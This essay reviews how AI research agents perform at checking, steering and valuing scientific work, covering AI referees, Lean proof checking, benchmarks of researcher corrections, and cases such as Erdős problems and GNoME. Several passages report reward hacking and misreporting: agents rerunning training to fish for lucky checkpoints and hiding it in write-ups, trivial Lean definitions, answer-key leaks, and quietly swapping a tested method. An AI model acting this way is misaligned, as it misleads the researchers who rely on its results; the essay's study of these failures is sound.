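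The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models that they could train or test themselves. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. This made many claims easy to recompute, and the agents' audits reproduced every headline finding they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

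One laboratory founded a journal in the final week. Its AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each, and they worked only from the text. In one test they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly. An objection was therefore only

(11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it hardly changes the odds that a draft is broken. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". With only 16 pairs of drafts the ratio is uncertain, but the referees would have to do far better to be useful for this decision.

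Reading the code worked better. When the referees stopped because their computing credit had run out, the editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

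After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7 per cent to 64.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Recomputing the original figure from the saved files would presumably have given the same result, because it had been calculated correctly from a flawed experiment.

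A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. The referees had therefore found many real problems, but the scripts had to be run to find out which major criticisms overturned a conclusion. Criticisms that can be scripted may also differ from those that can't, such as an objection to the research question.

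The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 per cent presented it as proof that there was no effect. A null result means only that the experiment did not detect one. An experiment may have only an even chance of detecting a real effect, and if it misses, rerunning the analysis will give the same null result. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, a service was refusing requests, and the agents plotted the resulting errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

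*A Society of AI Scientists* also compares 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the papers on ten-point scales without seeing who wrote them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for making claims that fitted the evidence, and 1.27 higher for details that help others reproduce the work. Human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

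Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) oversimplifies in reporting that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also worked only from the text, and in a separate test, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. A high score for careful claims is also hard to reconcile with the misread null results.

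The evidence on novelty is stronger, because a second comparison found a much larger gap in the same direction. The comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90 per cent introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' 125 main studies of the subject. Part of the difference arises because conferences select for novelty and the agents' server did not. Running the code would not have revealed the difference, since a study can reproduce perfectly without adding anything that matters.

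### What a proof assistant certifies

In mathematics, the check can be much stronger. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results by the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and people can inspect the kernel's code. If a proof passes without unproved assumptions, the formal statement has been proved unless the kernel is faulty, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

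People still have to make sure that the kernel has checked a complete proof. Lean has a placeholder that lets a mathematician assume a step and fill it in later. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of one model's results on one benchmark, which rejected 19 of 44 supposedly finished proofs because they relied on this placeholder. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could make Lean report success for a proof the kernel had not properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes any use of the placeholder.

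A shortcut in a definition doesn't appear in that list. An agent asked to prove that a program sorts lists could define "sorted" so that every list qualifies, which would make the proof valid but worthless. In one group of research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks (48 per cent) because of such shortcuts. This rate comes from a single experiment, and agents given other instructions might cheat much less.

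Honest translations go wrong too. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A mathematician who writes

(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n

may think that it is obviously true, but in Lean it fails for n = 0, where the left side equals 1. This kind of mistake can make a true theorem unprovable or turn a hard problem into an easy one.

A statement can also be true only because nothing can meet its conditions. One benchmark problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest shift after which it repeats. The translation required that no smaller number be a period, but zero always counts as a period because shifting by zero changes nothing. Nothing could meet that condition, so the translated statement was true whatever its conclusion.

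Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including false statements and conditions that nothing could satisfy. Dividing 398 by 10,000 gives 4 per cent, but this is not an error rate because several versions share the same problems. The checks also could not detect every statement that was provable but differed in meaning from the intended problem.

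Some errors are already in the source before translation. In one problem, the source gave the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Setting n = 1 gives x = 2, u = 1 and so y = 5, which makes the left side of the original equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had swapped x and u, and even a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake.

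### Comparing the statement with the intention

Because Lean checks the argument, the reader only has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the intended claim. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so this can save an enormous amount of work for the longest machine-written proofs. Torres describes a project to extract a readable argument from the Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about where certain functions equal zero. Mathematicians want that argument to understand why the hypothesis is true, though they don't need it to know that it is.

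The comparison still takes expertise, because a small difference in a definition can narrow a theorem. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the amount of computation grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. According to Torres, the theorem in the paper covers calculations that use division, while the Lean version covers only calculations without division. Lean therefore certifies the narrower result, and the rest depends on the paper's argument. A reader would notice the difference only by checking which operations the Lean definition allows.

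Agents can do some of this comparing. For one 2025 benchmark, models translated problems into Lean, and an automated filter compared each translation's meaning with that of the original problem. The filter rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts found further errors in the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose rechecking a random sample of comparisons made by people and by agents to see how often each gets them wrong, and whether agents already do better.

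The sample would have to be fairly large. If experts recheck 100 of an agent's comparisons and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, since

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

and a sample with no mistakes would then still turn up one time in twenty. The experts should also make their own comparison before they see the agent's. And if the same model wrote the formal statement and compared it with the original, it may misread the problem in the same way both times.

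## Choosing what to do next in a project

Checking a finished paper can't recover the weeks spent on a badly chosen experiment. Suppose the altered yeast barely grows, but neither does the normal yeast on the same plate. The biologist could run ten more plates, or could first check whether the instrument that measures growth is working. If it is, the biologist still has to decide whether the hypothesis about the gene has failed or somebody mixed the nutrients badly. After a month of improving the nutrients, the project may no longer be about the gene. Senior researchers routinely make such decisions for their students, and they now make them for research agents too.

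### Corrections from 26 projects

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, turned these decisions into a test. For about six months, senior researchers ran language-model agents on original projects in six fields, including applied mathematics, robotics and cell imaging, with all the work done on computers. The agents could keep experiments going for weeks, but the researchers reviewed the projects several times a day and stepped in when the work stalled or went in the wrong direction.

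The benchmark, from October 2026, contains 248 of these interventions from 26 projects. Each case pairs the agent's original plan with a plan based on the researcher's correction. The model being tested can read the code, logs and notes as they were before the correction, and then picks a plan. The corrected plan counts as the right answer.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the agent had done wrong. Some cases belong to several categories.

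| Category | Cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | Started a costly run before basic checks, or ran an experiment too small to answer the question |
| Focus | 122 | Tested a different claim, or optimized a stand-in for the real goal |
| Anomaly awareness | 88 | Overlooked a suspicious result that called for a check |
| Adapting | 65 | Kept its hypothesis or search strategy after results had shown what to change |
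| Evidence sufficiency | 47 | Declared success or failure too early |
| Repetition | 4 | Repeated work that had already given an answer |

A fixed rule such as "start small" would not prevent the planning errors. In one project, the agent wanted to begin with 200 items per condition on an untested set-up, and the corrected plan began with 20. In another, the agent planned three short training runs, which could only repeat a known failure caused by too little training. The corrected plan was to train a single model for the full 8,000 steps.

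### A scorer that skipped a step

An agent was working on a project to test whether a small language model would improve if it reused its layers, with small trainable parts added. The agent first needed test questions of graded difficulty for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model gave 480 answers across three groups of coding problems, and all were wrong. The agent wrote in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, so it planned to switch to a model with 2 billion parameters.

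The senior researcher kept the small model and told the agent to find suitable questions. A later audit found that the scorer had graded the raw text instead of first extracting each answer from it. Regrading the same 480 answers correctly showed that 70, or about 15 per cent, were right. The same faulty scorer would have graded a larger model's answers.

The agent was partly right about the small model, since four of the 12 slots in the planned question set were still empty after the regrading. The researcher also doesn't seem to have identified the fault when stepping in. The corrected plan includes the repair because Sun and colleagues reconstructed each plan from the intervention and what the project found afterwards. The right answer therefore contains some hindsight, although a model could have found the fault by reading the code available at the time.

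Five models each answered every case twice, once with the plans in each order, and seven of the ten answers to this case were correct. In one of the wrong answers, Claude Opus 5 accepted the agent's note and wrote that the problem was "not an evaluation bug". When asked to reconsider, it questioned the zeros and switched to the corrected plan. When asked again, it switched back, arguing that the same process had given normal scores to another set of coding problems, but the code shows that the process was different. Sun and colleagues call this kind of relapse "re-trapping".

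### Four parameters that stayed at zero

Another project studied how the settings of a cloth simulator should change with the fineness of its mesh so that the cloth keeps moving realistically. The agent had to fit six physical parameters to recordings of real cloth. It fixed four of them at zero and searched for the best values of the other two. The ten best fits it recorded all lay in the same corner of the search range, and it planned to search that range more finely.

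A best fit at the edge of the range suggests that better values lie outside it, or that the model leaves something out. A finer search of the same two parameters would not reveal a problem with the other four. The agent itself had set those four to zero in an earlier run, and kept reusing those values until they looked like a rule. The senior researcher pointed out that a lack of fitted values was no reason to set a physical property to zero. The corrected plan fits all six parameters and keeps the two-parameter fit for comparison.

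Only one of the ten answers favoured this plan. Opus 5 chose the narrower search both times and described the restriction as "human-authorized". It also raised concerns about cost and earlier trouble with the fitting. Sun and colleagues consider both relevant, but neither explained why the fits kept ending up in the corner.

The models did better when the anomaly was obvious from the numbers. In a robotics project, the agent had varied the stiffness of a simulated soft surface from a quarter of its normal value to eight times normal. Under a constant load, a simple spring would sink 1/32 as far at the stiffest setting as at the softest. The simulated surface sank about 212 to 222 millimetres at every setting, because its springs had reached the limit of their travel. In all ten answers, the models chose to check the simulation before going on.

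### How the models scored

The models date from July to September 2026. The first two columns below give their scores at medium reasoning effort, with and without access to the project record. The last column gives each model's best score among seven settings with the record. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | With the record | Plans only | Best with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
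| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | Not tested | Not applicable |

At medium effort, every model did worse with the record than without it. A likely reason is that the record contains the original agent's arguments for its plan, including the mistaken ones, and the models tended to accept them. For Astra, the difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared at the highest effort setting.

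Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. In the first review, the five models together corrected 422 wrong answers and changed 302 right ones to wrong. In the second, they corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong.

The human figure comes from 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who had not worked on the projects. They chose the corrected plan in 182 of 248 cases. They could ask an AI assistant to explain the project, so the figure is for people working with AI. The default assistant, Terra, had the lowest score of the five models at medium effort, so the researchers can't simply have adopted its preferences.

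### How the selection affects the scores

Every case began with a correction, so the benchmark leaves out decisions the senior researchers were happy with. Sun and colleagues then collected 120 answers to each case from the same five models and kept the cases where the answers varied. They made four exceptions after checking the corrected plans against the project documents.

A benchmark made only of decisions on which models disagree can greatly understate their overall accuracy. Suppose models face 1,000 research decisions. They all get 800 right and disagree about the other 200, where they are right 40 per cent of the time. Their overall accuracy is 88 per cent, but their score on a benchmark of the disputed cases would be 40 per cent. Sun and colleagues state that their scores do not measure accuracy on research decisions in general.

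The filter also affects the comparison with people. It removed cases that the models always got right or always got wrong, and people might have done differently on some of them. The ten-point gap between Astra's best score and the human score could therefore be larger or smaller on unfiltered decisions. A project also normally follows only one of the two plans, so it is hard to know how the rejected one would have turned out.

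### Six days with an open question

Choosing between two plans is easier than thinking of the better one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects, using one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was meant for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

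The agents did the engineering well. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, who were also colleagues of theirs, had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But Kirgis and colleagues rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

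The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own early ideas. The agents went wrong when they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and concluded from a poor result that the idea itself was bad. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

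More criticism would probably not have helped, because AI reviewers had already raised many of the experts' main objections. The reviewers listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Both facts may have made them harsher. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that the project had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably.

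The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Sol found real data, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that time went on trying out ideas, and it had little left for testing one properly. The team planned further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5, and announced regular repeats in its blog post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

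An agent can also drop the original question without giving up on the project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at automated research with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025. In one, the agent was supposed to test a new method for planning in an uncertain environment. Training was slow, and with 1 per cent of it done, the agent replaced the planning method with a simpler standard one, so the program no longer tested the original idea.

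Three of the four attempts failed, and people ended most of the failed runs. The fourth led to a paper accepted at Agents4Science, with a declared AI share of at least 95 per cent for design, analysis and writing. The conference form had no place to record the decisions to abandon the other projects.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results of a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper on the human method and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to beat a strong existing method.

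On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Sol's method slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for that. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When both agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by luck. Both recognized in their logs that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely.

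Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method, but did not fully solve the task. Fable 5.1 started to build the method, got several negative results and gave up on it. Researchers can seldom tell at the time whether an idea or its execution has failed, but here humans had already made the idea work, so the fault was probably in Fable 5.1's version. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better on it than models would have done a year earlier.

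### Evidence that agents can choose well

Agents have a better record where a score shows whether each step helped. In one contest, entrants train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on a single GPU. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on this task. It ranks Fable 5 first both at the task and at specification gaming, which means following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose.

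*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that follows a procedure to choose the next step. It starts from a published method and looks for a better one. It tests each idea on a small part of the data, and a second agent then gives one of three verdicts: discard the idea, test it in full, or keep working on the code. If a fixed number of revisions does not help, the system discards the idea. Allowing revisions is reasonable because one failed run isn't enough to tell whether the idea or its execution was bad. Later, the system removes parts of the method one at a time to see which cause the improvement.

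ScientistTwo improved on the human method for 86 of 107 problems, by 25.2 per cent on average. Its papers also scored higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. It did much better than the agents in the two-question study, but it had an easier starting point because people had already found a good question, a method to beat and a way to measure success.

The paper scores came from AI reviewers. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts in the two-question study rejected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. In *MLReplicate* (2026), another test of research systems, human reviewers were markedly more critical than the automated ones.

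Human judges rated AI-written papers more favourably in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026). Ten experts assessed 20 manuscripts on detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs, without knowing which an AI had written. They rated the AI papers as comparable in quality to papers from established medical-imaging conferences. The experts saw only the finished manuscripts, so they couldn't judge how many poor choices were made during the research.

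Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also had to choose their own next steps, with a single standing instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not stop. A wrong choice does less harm in theoretical work like theirs, because an agent can often check a step before building on it.

AI companies also report letting AI make more of the decisions about a project's direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly loose prompt. Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. *Technical primer*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, describes a larger role for people, who still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The two accounts may be compatible, because the few decisions people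 make can be important ones. If agents make 95 small changes of direction and a person makes five, those five can include the decision to drop the project.

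## Judging whether a result is useful

Once the project produces a result, somebody has to decide how useful it is. Suppose the biologist shows which enzyme the missing gene encodes. The finding may add a minor detail to what textbooks already contain, or it may point to a new drug, and more growth data won't show which.

### Correct, new, important and useful

A result is correct if the claim is true, and new if nobody had already established it. It is important if many other questions or decisions depend on it, and useful if it helps someone in understanding or in practice. A result can be correct without being new, new without being important, or important without being useful.

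In December 2025 an agent at Google DeepMind found a correct counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. The answer was not new, however. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that the problem was a variant of one set in 2012 for students competing for a place in China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

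The solution to Erdős Problem 728 is new but of little importance. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first Erdős problem recognized as solved by AI alone, and nobody has found an earlier solution. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts it among the minor problems solved with known methods. A problem's fame is also an unreliable sign of a result's importance. In 2026, AI found a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. The counterexample disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

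A result can also be important before it is much use to anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. It shows that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made the problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, so it was clearly important. But an engineer designing a pump probably can't use the proof, and its usefulness to mathematicians depends on what they can learn from a 166-page report. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the first two outside papers on the proof took it as given and examined what it depends on.

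A result can be useful without being new, so the four properties aren't steps that a result must meet in order. For five of the Erdős problems, the Google DeepMind agent found an already published solution. Finding these solutions added nothing new to mathematics, but it could save other people from working on solved problems.

### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Those five cases come from an unusually well-documented attempt to sort AI results by their worth. Feng and colleagues ran the agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems. "Open" here roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

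Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and a team of mathematicians then filtered them. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they worked quickly and accepted that they would misjudge some answers. The specialists on the team examined the 27 candidates that remained. When they were sure that a solution was correct but unsure whether it was new, they asked outside experts.

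| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |
| New answers worth a research paper on their own | 0 |

Feng and colleagues call an answer "meaningfully correct" if it solves the problem as Erdős intended it, either with a new argument or by pointing to a published one. A meaningfully correct answer therefore need not be new or important. The other 50 correct answers solved unintended versions of the problems. Sometimes the website, or Erdős's own paper, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had told it the website's conventions.

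For example, mathematicians use the word *convolution* for two ways of combining sequences f and g. In the additive version, the nth term is

Σ f(a) g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n

while the Dirichlet version takes the sum over all pairs with a × b = n. For n = 6, the first includes the pair 2 and 4, and the second includes 2 and 3. A statement may be hard to prove for one version and trivial for the other. A proof assistant would accept a valid proof of either.

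Erdős died in 1996, so the judges had to work out what he intended from his papers and from later work. This can be difficult, as it was with Problem 75. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution. Outside experts then explained that Erdős's own wording did not express the question he intended.

Searching for earlier solutions and working out the intended problems took longer than checking the mathematics. Nine solutions seemed new at one point, but the number fell to four as people found earlier work. The experts on the team thought that none of the four deserved its own paper and that some were at the level of student exercises. The best of them, the solution to Problem 1051, did lead to a research paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalized it.

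The judges were Aletheia's developers and their collaborators, who had a reason to be generous, so their low counts are fairly credible. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 (five new solutions and eight known ones, in the earlier split that the paper uses) include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The result also describes an agent from 2025, and AI systems have since solved much more important problems.

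### GNoME's list of crystals

In mathematics, a proof at least settles whether an answer is correct. Predicted materials are harder to judge because nobody has made most of them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million crystal structures. The Financial Times, quoted by Human Progress, described them as theoretically stable but not yet made, and said there were more than 45 times as many as had been found in the history of science.

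GNoME generated candidate structures and used neural networks to predict their energies. The main measure was how a candidate's energy compares with that of its competitors:

ΔE = E(candidate) − E(best mixture of competing compounds)

Both energies are per atom, and the mixture contains the same elements in the same proportions as the candidate. If ΔE is negative, the candidate should not break down into the mixture. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.10 units and the best mixture has −2.05. Then ΔE is −0.05, and the candidate counts as stable. The calculation doesn't show whether a chemist could make the compound, whether a disordered version is already known, or whether the compound would conduct electricity, store energy or be useful in any other way.

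In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the claims and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Their main recurring objection, quoted in The Stack, was that many entries assume an orderly arrangement of metal ions that is unlikely in reality. The same assumption caused trouble at the A-Lab, and Juelsholt found it again in newer prediction tools in 2025. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the entries materials, since only some new compounds lead to materials with a function.

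The critics called the project an exciting advance and its methods promising, but wanted more expertise in crystallography and in how chemists make compounds. A list of candidates can be valuable even if nearly all of them are useless. If one in 100,000 of GNoME's structures led to a better battery or solar cell, that would be 22 valuable materials.

But somebody would have to find those 22. The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, and at that rate a single laboratory would need about

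2,200,000 × 17 / 58 ≈ 645,000 days

or nearly 1,800 years, to try them all. The list is therefore much more useful to a chemist who already knows which properties to look for and which structures to distrust.

### Whether a result needs a human judge

In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) argues that discovery has no worth without human judgement. Tan reasons that nature doesn't rank discoveries, so what counts as an important problem or a breakthrough depends on what people value. Time, money and attention are limited, so somebody has to choose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Tan holds that these choices can't be left to machines, partly because a machine can't be held accountable for them. Tan also runs hypogenic.ai, a platform where scientists rate research ideas, and the argument supports that product.

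Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, similarly argues that science improves health only if it is aligned with human values, but that people disagree about values and can't easily translate them into instructions for a machine. Hosseini expects autonomous systems to produce a lot of poor or irrelevant work and leave people to find what is valuable in it. Hosseini would rather have AI check research done by people.

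The first part of the argument is persuasive. If nobody has an aim, nothing makes a new crystal better than a new arrangement of pebbles. But a person doesn't have to judge every result, because people can set the aim in advance and let a machine apply it. When Eve screened compounds against malaria, people had already chosen the disease and the target, so the software could rank thousands of compounds without anyone having to decide again whether malaria mattered.

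King's case for AI scientists relies on aims of this kind. King names climate change, food insecurity, antimicrobial resistance, cancer and future pandemics, and argues that science must become much more productive to deal with them and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. If King is right, insisting on a human verdict at every step will delay research and lead to more deaths. Hosseini replies that people already have enough evidence and plans for dealing with climate change, but lack the policy. King's argument seems strongest for problems like antimicrobial resistance, where a new drug would meet a need that everybody recognizes and a trial can show whether it works.

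Setting the aim in advance works less well when people don't yet know what they need, which the mathematician Henry Cohn considers the normal situation. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that outsiders can't just tell mathematicians what they want to know and collect the answers, because without understanding the subject they can't work out what to ask. The Erdős problems support this to some extent, because even a specialist's written question often failed to convey what the specialist wanted, and it took other specialists to notice.

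A result can also turn out to be useful even if nobody thought so at the time. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Erdős Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Feng and colleagues also mention a remark in a 1981 paper that answers Problem 1089, apparently without its authors realizing. Tao (2026) says that playful mathematics leads surprisingly often to advances in science and engineering, though very indirectly. A result can therefore have value even if nobody can judge it today, and there is a case for letting machines produce results and storing them. Somebody still has to connect the stored result with the later need. For Problem 1089, this took more than 40 years, and it happened because people were checking whether Aletheia's solution was new.

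### When a score replaces the judgement

Machines that search through many candidates usually need a number to rank them by, such as a crystal's stability or a paper's rating. The number is a stand-in for usefulness, and it is always somewhat wrong:

score = usefulness + error

Suppose that usefulness and error vary independently from one candidate to the next and that both follow a bell curve. For a candidate that scores above average, the expected usefulness above average is

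(score above average) × V_u / (V_u + V_e)

where V_u and V_e are the variances of usefulness and error. If the two are equal, a candidate that scores four points above average is on average only two points more useful. The top of the list is disappointing, but it is still better than the rest, and searching a longer list still helps.

The larger danger is that a system learns to raise the score without raising the usefulness. Both agents in Epoch AI's experiment did this by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. If such behaviour makes V_e nine times as large as V_u, the same four points correspond to only 0.4 points of usefulness.

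A model could instead learn to predict what experts value. Ratings like those on Tan's platform would be suitable training data, and in *A Society of AI Scientists* two Gemini models already rated papers for novelty and significance. Such a model might judge ordinary work well and save experts a lot of reading. But it would still learn its standard from people, along with mistakes like the rejection of Shechtman's quasicrystal. Agents trying to raise their scores from the model may also find papers that it overrates. Laboratories would have to keep collecting new expert judgements to detect this.

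### The Fields medallists' declaration

Solving open problems has long been a measure of achievement for mathematicians, and AI companies now use it to evaluate their models. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 unsolved Erdős problems, though it cautions that they don't represent all of mathematics.

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against this use of open problems. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that it came out of a week of discussions. The medallists had no time for a wider consultation like the one behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. More than 7,200 people had signed the new declaration by 16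 September. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). Liu (2026) explains the reasoning in a Chinese news report, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*. A famous problem used to be a landmark because whoever solved it had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it, and some of the ideas became widely used tools decades later. Companies competing to solve the most problems can produce answers without new methods or the work that makes them understandable and useful. The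 medallists also object that hurried announcements leave too little time to extract new ideas and credit earlier work. They don't ask mathematicians to reject AI, which they think could speed up understanding.

In terms of the formula, the medallists think the score once tracked usefulness well because of how people solved problems, and that machines have weakened this connection.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priority and many fall in between. Gowers thinks this range has been good for mathematics, and does not want to suggest to a large fraction of mathematicians that their temperament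 is wrong. Gowers discloses free, early access to OpenAI's models but no payment from the company.

Other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and sees no reason to treat a machine-checked proof differently. Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury and suggests that mathematical truths may have value whether or not people can understand them. This directly contradicts Tan, but Nguyen concludes that people should welcome the truths "that we find useful", which makes human use the standard again. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most. Doğan complains that universities and journals have for decades rewarded the number of papers,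 and that the medallists missed a chance to demand a change.

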